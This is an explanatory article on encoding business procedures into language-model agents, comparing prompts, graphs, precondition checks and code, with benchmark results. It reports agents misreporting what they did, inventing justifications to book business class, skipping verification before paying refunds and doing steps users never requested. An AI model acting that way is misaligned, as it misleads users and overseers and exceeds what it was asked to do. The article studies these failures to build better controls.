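# Standard operating procedures and fixed workflows for language-model agents

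## What it means to fix an agent's procedure

A language-model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. The model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are software functions such as a database query, a web search or a payment, and by writing control code that runs the model repeatedly and executes the tool calls it outputs. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process applications. For much of this work they already have a standard operating procedure (SOP), a written, step-by-step description of how the company wants a recurring task done.

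Since 2023, many developers have built fixed steps into their agents instead of letting the model choose what to do next. Some put the steps in the model's instructions, and others put them in a graph or in program code. These methods can guarantee different things. Fixed steps can make an agent easier to predict and audit, but they also limit it to the cases that the people who wrote the procedure foresaw. Developers disagree about how much of that limitation is worth accepting.

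### The agent loop

An agent works in turns. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on language models that control robots, describes a turn in a way that also fits coding agents. The control code, which developers call the scaffold or harness, first gathers the context, which consists of the instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this and names a tool and its inputs. The control code runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins. The task ends when the model replies without naming a tool.

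The model therefore never accesses a database or a bank account directly. It writes a request, and other software executes or rejects it. Any method of controlling an agent from outside relies on this separation between request and execution.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard early form, in which each turn has a thought, an action and an observation. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ, which contains all earlier actions and all observations so far, and it chooses its next action *a*ₜ using a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). ReAct expands the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action from *L* that changes the context but not the outside world.

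The ReAct question-answering agent could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers then read 200 runs by hand and found an error specific to ReAct, in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Models have improved much since then, but developers still use the ReAct loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found variations of it in all of them.

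### One refund, run two ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived broken and to ask for a refund. The shop's SOP has four steps: identify the customer, check the order, check eligibility under the refund rules, and pay or refuse. A developer has written one tool for each of the first three steps and one for making the payment.

In a model-directed agent, the developer puts the SOP into the model's instructions and starts the loop. The model reads the complaint and calls the customer lookup. It then calls the order tool, finds two kettles on the account and asks the customer which one broke. After the reply, it checks eligibility, pays, and writes a closing message. This run followed the SOP and handled a complication that the SOP does not mention. But nothing outside the model enforces the SOP, so on the next complaint the same model might look at the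 order first, or pay straight away because the complaint was convincing.

In a fixed workflow, a short program calls the customer lookup and halts if it finds no match. It then calls the order tool and the eligibility check, and a condition in the code sends the run to payment or to refusal. The model extracts the name and order number from the letter, judges whether "the lid came off in my hand" counts as damage under the rules, and writes the reply, but it does not control whether the eligibility check runs. The program can handle a request for a new kettle instead of a refund only if somebody wrote a step for it.

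Both versions use the same model, tools and refund rules, but they differ in what chooses the next step. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a software framework for switching between these two approaches. A developer can attach a system's top-level function either to an ordinary Python program that calls the tools in a set order or to a ReAct loop with the same tools.

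### Workflows, agents and what lies between

The most widely used terms for the two designs come from *Building effective agents*, an essay for developers that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024. It defines workflows as systems in which "predefined code paths" coordinate models and tools, and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The software developer Simon Willison complained, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, that most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everyone shares their definition. He praised the essay for stating its definition and keeping to it.

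Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability and consistency matter, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and it notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition such as a maximum number of turns. The kind of task alone evidently does not determine the design, since Anthropic's examples of both approaches include refunds. One example of a workflow routes refund requests to a separate process, while one example of work that suits an agent is customer support, including issuing refunds.

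Some systems combine fixed steps with steps the model directs itself. The payments company Stripe runs unattended coding agents called minions, which by March 2026 were generating more than a thousand proposed code changes a week (InfoQ, 2026). According to Stripe's *Minions*, each run follows a "blueprint", a sequence of steps defined in code. Some steps, such as checking the code's style or submitting the change, don't involve a model. Others, such as "Implement task", start an agent loop in which the model makes its own decisions until the task is done. Automated tests run after the change is submitted. If a test fails and no automatic fix exists, the model gets one more try. After the second round of tests, the change goes back to a human whatever the result.

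A minion is part agent and part workflow. Inside the "Implement task" step, the model picks every action, but it has no control over what happens between steps and can't give itself a third attempt. The shop could build its refund system the same way, with four steps in a fixed order and a loop inside the eligibility check where the model chooses its own actions, such as reading the courier's records or asking for a photograph, before it decides.

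*Workflow vs. Agent*, a practitioner's essay, classifies systems by who controls the next action while the system is running, and treats the answer as a point on a spectrum. A loop doesn't show that a system is an agent, since a scripted system can loop too. A team of agents that talk to one another may be following a script whose every branch somebody wrote beforehand, and a system that draws up a plan may rewrite it halfway through. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which concerns the customs codes of traded goods, likewise arranges designs by how much planning the model may do. Even when the model may do a lot of planning, a developer can still fix the conditions for starting and ending a run. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) proposes a written specification of what starts a run, what counts as done, how to verify it and when to stop, and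 leaves the work in between to the model. Describing which decisions a developer has fixed is usually more informative than labeling the system a workflow or an agent.

### How the practice arose

AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the open-ended agent famous. A user typed in a goal, and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 break it into smaller tasks and work through them with web and file tools. It quickly attracted a large following, and complaints. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) says it tended to get stuck in loops, especially on complex or ambiguous problems, and could not detect when it had gone off task. *On AutoGPT*, a forum post from the same year, adds that it left tasks half-finished. A developer told Fast Company Middle East about another agent that was meant to do market research on waterproof shoes but got stuck on shoelaces. When a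 reviewer for Tom's Hardware had AutoGPT write a company website, it did not ask for any of the details a human contractor would have wanted, and it produced generic copy. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with one another and with the repetition that Yao and colleagues had already seen in ReAct.

Developers responded by taking back some of the decisions. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, described the AutoGPT loop in *LangGraph* (2024) as the simplest and most ambitious design, because it leaves almost all decisions to the model. Companies putting agents into production often needed more control. They might want to force the agent to call a particular tool first, as the shop would with its customer lookup, or to change the instructions at different stages of the task. LangChain therefore built a library in which the developer specifies the permitted steps as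 a graph. By then, *MetaGPT* had already built the procedures of a software company into a team of agents.

The ideas predated language-model agents. Companies had long written SOPs for their staff and run these procedures on workflow engines, programs that execute a formally described business process. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces agent workflows back to business process management. Telephone menus and early chatbots led users through scripted dialogues, and AI researchers had broken tasks into steps by hand for decades.

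The models of 2023 were weak by present standards. On WorkBench, a set of 690 simulated office tasks, the best completion rate rose from 31.3% in early 2023 to 97.7% in mid-2026, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026). An agent wandering off task is now a much smaller worry, but a shop may still have to show an auditor that it checked every refund, however good the model is.

### Measuring a run

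The final answer alone cannot show whether the agent carried out the procedure, so researchers use several measures. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) defines the main ones exactly. The table applies them to ten imaginary runs of the refund agent.

| Measure | What it counts | Ten refund runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Runs that end in the right decision, however they got there | 8 of 10 |
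| Adherence | Runs that carried out the prescribed steps | 7 of 10 |
| Path consistency | Among adherent runs, those with the most common sequence of tool calls | 5 of 7 |
| Grounded success | Runs that were both right and adherent | 6 of 10 |
| Cost per task | Total spending divided by the number of tasks | $0.40 ÷ 10 = $0.04 |

Eight runs reached the right decision but only six were grounded, so two got there without following the procedure. In one of them, the model read a persuasive letter about a broken kettle and immediately called the payment tool. The customer was genuine, the order existed and the rules allowed a refund, so the decision was correct and counts towards task success. But if the model responds to another persuasive letter in the same way, it may refund someone who never bought a kettle.

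Schabert and Peters detect such runs by coverage. If *N* is the set of tools that a case calls for and *C* the set that the model called, coverage is |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|, and a run counts as adherent at 0.5 or more. The run that only paid scores 1/4 and fails. But the threshold is loose enough that a run that identified the customer and then paid would pass with 2/4, without looking at the order or the rules. Because the formula ignores the sequence of calls, a run that paid first and checked afterwards would get a full score. Schabert and Peters acknowledge both weaknesses. They kept the loose threshold because some procedures branch or end early for good reasons, and because their benchmark does not list the tools that each case truly requires.

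Even by this lenient standard, models in some settings often reach the right answer without following the procedure. On 90 tasks that involved verifying business customers, with the whole SOP in the model's instructions, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs below the threshold. For Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four models, 34 of 71 correct answers came from such runs.

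Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a similar result "corrupt success". They studied three models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop and includes refund requests. Their score multiplies task success by six yes-or-no checks, including whether the agent obeyed company policy, described that policy correctly and did what it claimed to have done, so one failed check reduces the score to zero. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's reported successes failed at least one check. Corrupt success covers more than skipped steps, since it includes an agent that checks everything and pays the right refund but misquotes a rule to the customer. GPT-5, one of the models tested, was the judge. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

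Some violations also matter more than others, so a compliance figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rules it covers. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got a perfect outcome score. One frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the system's protocol but may not change the outcome.

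Cost is easier to measure. Kumar and colleagues report dollars per 100 cases, and *WorkBench Revisited* divides the total bill by the number of tasks, which gives $0.355 per task for Claude Fable 5 and $0.017 for DeepSeek-V4-pro. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-pro completed 84.2% and caused harmful side effects in 12.8%. Skipping checks also makes a run cheaper, so Schabert and Peters report the cost per grounded answer as well, which excludes correct refunds made without the checks.

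## Ways to encode a procedure and what each guarantees

A developer can encode a written procedure as text in the model's prompt, as a graph that controls what the model sees, as conditions that an action must meet before it runs, or as an ordinary program that calls the model when needed. None of these forms guarantees that the procedure itself is good.

*FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone service for booking hospital appointments in Beijing, an example that works for all four ways of encoding a procedure. The agent first checks that the service covers the hospital the caller wants, then that the hospital has the right department, and then looks for a free slot at the requested time. If it finds one, it registers the caller. Otherwise it searches other hospitals and, if the caller is willing, registers the caller at one of those.

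Shi and colleagues treat a procedure as a directed graph *G* without loops. Each node is one operation, such as a question to the caller or a tool call, and the arrows show which operations must come first. At turn *t* the agent chooses an action *a*ₜ using *G* and *H*ₜ₋₁, the record of the conversation so far. The first two encodings differ in how much of *H* and *G* the model gets.

### Text in the prompt

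The simplest encoding gives the model everything:

*a*ₜ ← *M*(*H*ₜ₋₁, *G*⁽ᶠ⁾)

Here *M* is the model and *G*⁽ᶠ⁾ is the graph written in format *f*, such as plain English, pseudocode or flowchart notation. One model reads the whole history and procedure and picks the next action.

A hospital agent of this kind easily handles a conversation that strays from the procedure. If the caller breaks off to ask about a symptom, the model can answer and then return to the booking. But, as with the model-directed refund agent, the developer can be sure only that the procedure was in the prompt, because nothing outside the model enforces the steps. The model might even tell the caller that the booking succeeded without having called the registration tool, which is Shi and colleagues' example of a serious error.

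Written instructions can make an agent more likely to follow a procedure. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for a bank, where an agent must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. Without extra instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verification in 41.7% of tasks. With three files of written procedure added to its prompt, it did so in 15.6%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The files made no significant difference to compliance in models that already obeyed the rule nearly all the time.

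### A graph that controls what the model sees

In the second encoding, the scaffold keeps track of the current node *v* and gives the model only what belongs to it:

*a*ₜ ← *M*ᵛ(φᵛ(*H*ₜ₋₁), ψᵛ(*G*))

The function φᵛ selects the part of the history visible at *v*, ψᵛ selects the part of the graph that leads on from *v*, and *M*ᵛ is the model attached to that node. Commercial agent builders such as Coze, Dify and Flowise work this way. Step-level delivery, which releases one step of a procedure at a time, is closely related.

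At the department node, the hospital agent's model might receive the caller's last few messages and a single tool, the department check. It cannot register anyone at this point because it has no registration tool. Once the check succeeds, the code moves the run to the slot search. If every path to registration goes through the slot search and the scaffold withholds all other tools, the agent cannot register anyone without searching first.

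The graph does not guarantee that the model passes the right arguments. A caller who wants cardiac surgery may end up with a slot in cardiology even though every step followed the graph. In many systems the model also classifies what the caller wants and the code follows the arrow for that class, so the model in effect chooses the transition. The graph is also awkward to extend. Shi and colleagues point out that to let callers pause a booking and ask about a medical condition, a developer has to add arrows out of many nodes and back again.

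A graph can also fail to enforce the rule it was built to enforce. Lim and colleagues wrote a state machine for the bank, with phases such as verification, planning and execution. Code chose the phase and limited which tools were available in it, and a run that reached execution without a verified customer went back to verification. The rule applied to the choice of phase and not to the tools themselves, so a change could still go through if it was requested while the code had the phase wrong. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the model and all the relevant documents supplied, 4.4% of tasks contained a change before verification, compared with 4.3% without the state machine. Task success was 46.2% without the state machine and 20.0% with it.

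The researchers then removed the phases and attached the same rule directly to every tool that changes data. None of the 467 changes in the new runs happened before verification, and task success was 49.0%. The cost per task rose from $0.009 to $0.022 because some conversations became longer. The new agent also had all its tools available at every turn, so moving the rule does not fully explain the recovery in task success. It does explain the drop to zero violations, because a rule attached to a tool applies regardless of which phase the code has recorded.

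### A condition on every action

The rule on the bank's tools is an example of the third encoding. The model chooses its own next step, and a check outside the model blocks any action whose preconditions are unmet. Runtime contracts extend this idea.

FlowAgent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, combines such checks with a procedure in the prompt. Developers write the procedure in FlowAgent's Procedure Description Language, which has three parts. The first gives the workflow's name and purpose. The second defines the nodes, which are either tools or answers to the caller, and their preconditions. For instance, the preconditions for the slot search are the hospital check and the department check. The third sets out the procedure in a mixture of pseudocode and natural language.

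Two kinds of controller then use the preconditions. Before the model chooses an action, a pre-decision controller works out which nodes are out of reach and adds this information to the prompt. Shi and colleagues call this soft control because the model may ignore the information. A post-decision controller provides hard control by checking the action the model proposes. If a precondition is unmet, the controller blocks the action and sends the model an explanation, and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts per turn. Other controllers limit repeated tool calls and the length of the conversation.

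Suppose the caller says, "Just tell me the result of the appointment," before the agent has made one. A model might reply with an invented result. In FlowAgent, telling the caller the result is a node with registration as its precondition, so the hard controller rejects the reply.

Preconditions guarantee that if an action runs, its prerequisites ran earlier. They don't guarantee that the action runs, so an agent that lets the caller hang up before the action runs has violated no precondition. Preconditions that only name earlier calls also don't constrain those calls' arguments or results. In FlowAgent's example run, a caller switches from Hospital A to Hospital B, and the agent checks the new hospital, as the procedure requires. But the check on Hospital A would already satisfy a precondition that requires only that the hospital check has run.

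More expressive rules can close some of these gaps. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Applied to the hospital, one of their rules would read

¬search(*h*, *d*) **W** checked(*h*, *d*)

where **W** means "weak until": the agent may not search for slots at hospital *h* and department *d* until it has checked that same pair. A check on Hospital A no longer counts for Hospital B. MENTOR adds separate constraints on arguments, because order alone doesn't cover them. In its travel-booking tests, agents often tried to book business class after inventing an "urgent reason" for the trip. A rule that the distance check must come before the booking would have let this through.

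MENTOR also handles required actions that the agent has not taken. It blocks the call that ends a run while a required booking is still outstanding, and it suggests possible next steps. Anand and colleagues found that an agent can keep repeating a blocked call and never finish if it receives refusals without advice.

These checks are only as accurate as the rules and records they rely on. MENTOR uses language models to translate the company's manual into logic, and another model to turn the task and some tool results into formal events while the agent runs. The translation ends when the rules agree with a set of test runs or the attempts run out, and Anand and colleagues say that such agreement does not prove that the rules capture the manual. In one run described in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the encoded plan contained a false dependency, so the system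 marked a legitimate step as blocked and the agent left it undone.

The hospital procedure, which Shi and colleagues print in a short and a full version, has a similar problem. The full version requires only a department check before the agent searches other hospitals, but the short version requires an attempt to register first. If a caller's first choice was full, a controller that enforced the short version would block searches elsewhere until the agent had tried to book a nonexistent slot.

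A check can also allow actions the user didn't request. In some runs described in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, an agent received a request for a step whose prerequisites were unfinished, so it completed them unasked and then did the step. Each call was permissible when it ran. Similarly, a hospital agent could register a caller who only asked about free slots, because searching for slots satisfies the precondition for registration and the check doesn't require the caller's consent.

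### What FlowAgent's tests found

Shi and colleagues wanted the controllers to improve compliance without making the agent rigid, so they tested the agent with and without three kinds of out-of-workflow requests. In intent switching, the user cancels the request or changes part or all of it, for example by moving an appointment from 3 pm to 4 pm. In procedure jumping, the user skips ahead or goes back. In irrelevant answering, the user avoids the agent's question by changing the subject or replying with another question.

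The tests used 26 workflows from the SGD dialogue dataset, 24 from the STAR dialogue dataset, and six that Tencent based on its own business. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each conversation achieved the user's main goal. The comparison agents were ReAct loops with the procedure in the prompt as prose, code or a flowchart. The table shows the percentage of successful conversations. For ReAct, it gives the best result of the three versions in each case.

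| Model and dataset | FlowAgent, ordinary | ReAct, ordinary | FlowAgent, out-of-workflow | ReAct, out-of-workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Tencent | 67.7 | 62.5 | 32.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o, STAR | 42.8 | 40.2 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o, SGD | 32.8 | 34.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-72B, Tencent | 44.3 | 41.7 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2-72B, STAR | 18.4 | 16.7 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-72B, SGD | 30.8 | 28.8 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

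In ordinary conversations, FlowAgent is slightly ahead in five of the six rows and behind in the other. The Tencent set has only about a hundred conversations, so a difference of five percentage points there is about five conversations. FlowAgent's relative lead is much larger when users depart from the procedure, but its success rate with GPT-4o still falls by more than half on the Tencent workflows and by about three quarters on the other two sets. The paper calls this a slight decline, but that better describes the change in the share of subtasks completed, which fell from 85% to 75% on the Tencent workflows.

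FlowAgent did better when the researchers judged single replies instead of whole conversations. With Qwen2-72B on the Tencent workflows, it passed 71.7% of out-of-workflow turns, compared with 68.4% of ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-workflow turns involving fewer tool calls and conditions. An agent can evidently reply sensibly to an interruption and still fail to complete the task.

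The researchers removed the controllers in stages to see which mattered, again using out-of-workflow requests. On the Tencent workflows, success fell from 57.3% to 55.7% without the hard controllers and to 43.8% without either kind. STAR showed a similar pattern. On SGD, most of the benefit came from the hard controllers, and removing them cut success from 16.7% to 8.3%. This experiment's starting figures don't match those in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the differences within the experiment are informative. They suggest that telling the model what it cannot yet do often helps more than stopping it afterwards.

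Two features of the tests limit what they show about the encodings. First, the ReAct agents were told to apologise and decline when a user asked about anything outside the workflow, while FlowAgent was told to keep the conversation going. Some of FlowAgent's advantage with unexpected requests may come from that difference in instructions. Second, the paper measures compliance by task success, progress and choice of tools. It does not report how often each agent broke a precondition, the failure that the hard controllers are meant to prevent.

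### A program that calls the model

In the fourth encoding, the procedure is an ordinary program. In the hospital example, the program would run the hospital check, apologise and stop if the hospital isn't covered, and otherwise run the department check and the slot search. It would call the model to extract the hospital, department and time from what the caller says, and to judge whether the caller accepts another hospital. The model's answer can affect which branch the program takes, but the model can't add or skip a step.

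The program gives a stronger guarantee than a precondition check because it makes the slot search happen, whereas the check only blocks a registration without one. But the program does not check whether the model extracted the right hospital, and it will search the wrong one without raising an error. It will also carry out a defective procedure exactly as written. The full version that Shi and colleagues print has a branch for a caller who accepts another hospital but none for a caller who declines. If the caller declined, a model reading the procedure as text would probably thank them and say goodbye, but a program that followed it literally would have no reply to give.

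Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) built their Source Code Agent on this pattern in *Blueprint First, Model Second*. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most general argument for it in *LLM-as-Code*, where they call letting the model decide the order of steps a "category error".

1. A workflow mixes two kinds of operation. Looping, branching and sequencing are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. Understanding a sentence or judging a case has no single correct output and calls for reasoning under uncertainty.
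2. Programming languages already loop, branch and sequence perfectly, however long the task is and however anyone phrases the instructions.
3. A language model samples every output from a probability distribution, including the outputs that decide what happens next.
4. The chance of a correct decision at each step is therefore below one, and the chance that a whole run is correct shrinks as the run gets longer.
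5. Better prompts, stronger models and retries improve the odds at each step without making them certain. Forcing the output into a valid format controls the form of a decision and not its content.

Qi and colleagues conclude that no sampled decision can guarantee compliance, so a developer who needs a loop to run *n* times has to write it in code. Their example is an agent that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. If the model runs the process, it may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop avoids these errors and leaves the model only the summaries to write. They limit the claim to workflows with a known structure, and accept that open-ended research or brainstorming may go better when the model directs the process.

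They also built an agent this way to operate a computer through its screen, and tested it on three domains of the OSWorld benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 93.5% of the web browser tasks, 80.0% of the tasks that involve several applications and 100% of the operating system tasks. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% with up to 100 steps per task, while the new agent used at most 15. These results are encouraging, but the two systems differ in more than what controls the loop, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from that difference.

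### How much a guarantee is worth

If a guarantee means certainty, the argument is sound for rules that exist only in the prompt. It is less conclusive about whether the model or a program should choose the next step. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the model chose every step and still made no unauthorised change, because the tools enforced the rule. The argument supports enforcing firm rules outside the model, which a precondition on a tool can do as well as a program can.

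A program also guarantees only that the steps run as written, even if they are the wrong steps. In the full hospital procedure, the call ends with an apology if registration fails, while in the short version the agent looks for another hospital. Code would enforce either version equally reliably, but at most one is what the people running the service want.

The lack of certainty doesn't matter much if errors are rare enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, asked GPT-4.1 mini for one move at a time and completed them all without an error.

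MAKER relies on voting. For each move it samples answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, and it discards answers that are too long or badly formatted. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose the model errs once in 500 moves. With a single answer per move, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, as in MAKER, the formula gives it a 99.2% chance. The lead needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so extra reliability takes fairly few extra votes. Qi and colleagues are right that retries never bring the error rate to zero, but a developer can choose how small to make it by setting the required lead.

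Voting works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one and errors are largely independent. If a model consistently misreads a refund rule, more votes will confirm the mistake. In MAKER, every prompt contained the strategy for the puzzle, and a program divided the task into single moves, ran the loop and counted the votes. MAKER is therefore an example of the fourth encoding, with the model making a very large number of small decisions, and it does not show that a model could have organised the work itself.

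### When a fixed workflow wins

A simple example with invented values illustrates how a language model's errors trade off against the gaps in a procedure.

Suppose a task takes *n* steps. Let *c* be the chance that the model picks the right next step, and *s* the chance that it does that step well. A model-directed agent has to do both at every step, so it succeeds with probability (*cs*)ⁿ. In a fixed workflow the code picks the steps, so *c* drops out. But the workflow can succeed only in cases that the written procedure covers. If *q* is coverage, the share of real cases that the procedure handles correctly if followed, the workflow succeeds with probability *q*·*s*ⁿ. The factor *s*ⁿ appears on both sides and cancels, so the workflow wins only if

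*q* > *c*ⁿ

The table gives this threshold for tasks of different lengths.

| Chance of picking the right next step (*c*) | 5 steps | 12 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Suppose a task has 12 steps, the procedure covers 90% of cases, and the model does each step well 99% of the time. A fixed workflow then succeeds in 80% of cases. A model-directed agent succeeds in only 70% if the model picks the right next step 98% of the time, but in 87% if it does so 99.8% of the time. The workflow would have to cover 98% of cases to outperform that more accurate agent. Longer tasks favour the workflow, provided its coverage doesn't shrink as the task grows.

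The model assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from one, and that the workflow fails in every case it doesn't cover. It also counts a skipped check as a failure even if the final answer is right. Each assumption shifts the threshold in a predictable direction.

Recovery helps the model-directed agent. If it notices and undoes half of its wrong choices, a *c* of 0.98 behaves like 0.99, and the 12-step threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.89. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure. In 31%, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Since they studied only failures, their figures don't measure how often agents recover and go on to succeed.

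It is also doubtful that steps succeed or fail independently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same kind of formula: with a constant accuracy *p* per step and no recovery, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *x* is about ln(*x*)/ln(*p*). A model that is 99% accurate per step therefore has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. The researchers then gave models a full plan for keeping a running total and found that accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted mistakes earlier in the conversation, though models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

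That experiment bears on *s*, how well a model does a step. If a program gives the model a short, clean context for each step while the agent works from a long and error-filled one, *s* differs between the two and no longer cancels. If *s* is 0.99 for the workflow and 0.98 for the agent, the 12-step threshold at *c* = 0.98 drops from 0.78 to 0.69. But a rigid scaffold can make individual steps worse. Lim and colleagues' bank state machine lowered the accuracy of the arguments in data-changing calls in nine of ten comparisons.

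Variation between cases works against the workflow. If *c* is 1 in half the cases and 0.96 in the other half, the average is still 0.98, but the 12-step threshold is 0.81 instead of 0.78. Similar variation makes it hard to test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) suggested that it might, so that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, concluding that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, which plot success against the length of different tasks, can't establish whether the risk is constant or declining. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk. Repeated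 runs of the same task are more informative, but they also require further assumptions.

The treatment of uncovered cases is probably the least realistic part. A workflow that recognises one can pass it to a person, as the hospital procedure does when a hospital lacks the requested department. If coverage is 70% and half of the remaining cases end in an acceptable handover, the workflow does as well as one with 85% coverage.

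Agents also seem to pick steps less accurately in cases the procedure did not foresee, which the calculation does not account for. In FlowAgent's tests with GPT-4o and the Tencent procedures written as prose in the prompt, the ReAct agent's success rate fell from 62.5% to 18.0% when users made out-of-workflow requests. If *u* is the chance that the agent picks every step correctly in an uncovered case, the workflow does better when *q*(1 − *c*ⁿ) > (1 − *q*)*u*. With *u* = 0.3 and 12 steps, the threshold for *q* falls from 0.78 to 0.58 for *c* = 0.98, and from 0.98 to 0.93 for *c* = 0.998. A very accurate agent can therefore still do worse than a workflow that covers 95% of cases, if the agent handles the other 5% badly.

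## Software teams simulated by agents with fixed roles

In 2023, two research groups built MetaGPT and ChatDev, which organise language-model agents as a small software company with fixed roles and a fixed order of work. MetaGPT did much to popularise the term "standard operating procedure" among agent developers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both systems as hard-wiring a particular organisational structure. Their original scores come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are now outdated, but the designs are still worth studying because the researchers removed parts of each system to see which ones mattered.

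### One request through MetaGPT

MetaGPT simulates a company with five employees, all played by language models. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2024, demonstrate it on a one-sentence request for a Python program in which the user can draw an image. The roles work in this order:

| Role | What it must produce |
|---|---|
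| Product manager | A requirements document with goals, user stories, a comparison with competing products and a list of requirements |
| Architect | A design that lists the files, data structures and interfaces, with a diagram of how the parts call one another |
| Project manager | A task list that treats each code file as a separate task |
| Engineer | The code |
| QA (quality assurance) engineer | Unit tests, which are short programs that check one part of the code |

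In the demonstration, the architect chooses a standard Python library for windows and buttons and lists four files. The engineer writes one of them, a class with a button that opens a colour chooser and stores the user's choice. The QA engineer then writes tests to check that the colour starts as black and can change.

The agents communicate through a shared message pool rather than directly. Each publishes its document there and subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, so the architect receives the requirements document and can ignore the tests. An agent starts work only after it has received every document it depends on.

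In early versions, agents checked code only by reading it, and they overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added "executable feedback", in which the engineer agent writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the agent compares the code with the requirements and the design, corrects it and reruns the tests, up to three times.

### Documents instead of conversation

The documents were a response to what Hong and colleagues call cascading hallucinations, in which one agent invents a detail and the next may treat it as fact and build on it. Chat makes this worse because each agent passes on its own version of the message it received. Agents playing roles also drifted into small talk, such as asking whether another agent had eaten lunch.

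A document with fixed headings leaves less room for irrelevant text and makes a missing item easier to spot. Later agents can also read the original document in the message pool. If the product manager specifies that drawings must save as image files, the engineer can read that requirement even if the architect didn't repeat it.

However, a fixed format can't ensure that the contents are right, as the paper's demonstration shows. The user asks for a drawing program, but the printed requirements document describes a colour meter that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The architect's design is also for a colour meter, and under the heading for anything unclear it states that the requirement is clear. The demonstration ends with a picture of a working drawing program, so the printed documents may come from different runs. But in a real run, an error like this could survive every handover,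 because each document would agree with the one before it.

### How much of MetaGPT's gain came from the procedure

Hong and colleagues first tested MetaGPT on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427). Using GPT-4, it solved 85.9% and 87.7% on the first attempt. Without feedback from running the code, it scored 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points lower. The paper compares the HumanEval result with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone. On those figures, the feedback accounts for 4.2 points of the 18.9-point gain, and the roles and documents appear to account for the other 14.7.

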